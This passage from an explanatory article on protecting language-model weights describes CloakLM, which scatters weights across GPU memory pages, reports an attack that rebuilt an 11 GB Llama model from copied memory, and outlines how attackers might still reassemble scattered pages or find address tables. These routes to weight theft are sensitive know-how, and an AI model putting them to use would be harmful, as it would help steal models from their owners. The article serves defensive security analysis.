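In the tests, the attacker knew the model's architecture and one correct answer, and tried different arrangements of the copied memory until the rebuilt model gave that answer. This recovered up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but failed within the same time when CloakLM was used, even for models of 64 MB. Scattering the pages did not measurably slow text generation. Shuffling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the extra PCIe traffic added about nine seconds to the loading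 time of an 8-billion-parameter model.

The failed attack is weak evidence, for the same reason that a huge number of possible keys didn't protect the permutation locks. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits fills roughly 7,600 pages. If it was fine-tuned from an open model, an attacker could match its pages to parts of the parent with about 58 million comparisons. A frontier model with no public parent would be harder to reassemble, but an attacker might still find useful patterns in the weights, or find the address tables, which GPUs often keep in the same memory that the attacker has copied.

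The extra traffic only delays a thief. With it, copying 48 GB took a little over eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. At that rate, copying 1.1 trillion parameters at 8 bits each would take about three hours.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They don't claim to stop anyone who controls the operating system or can read the address tables. CloakLM could therefore make theft harder for another tenant in a rented data centre, but it wouldn't protect weights on a machine the customer runs.

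### Use in real products

None of the splitting research described so far documents a shipped product that protects its weights this way. The closest case is STIP's three-month trial, but STIP hides the weights from a rented cloud rather than from a customer who has the device. Companies may still ship such products without publishing their methods.

The whole-model designs for phones are also research prototypes. Nvidia's confidential mode is commercially available, but according to Jain and colleagues, most language models still run without it.
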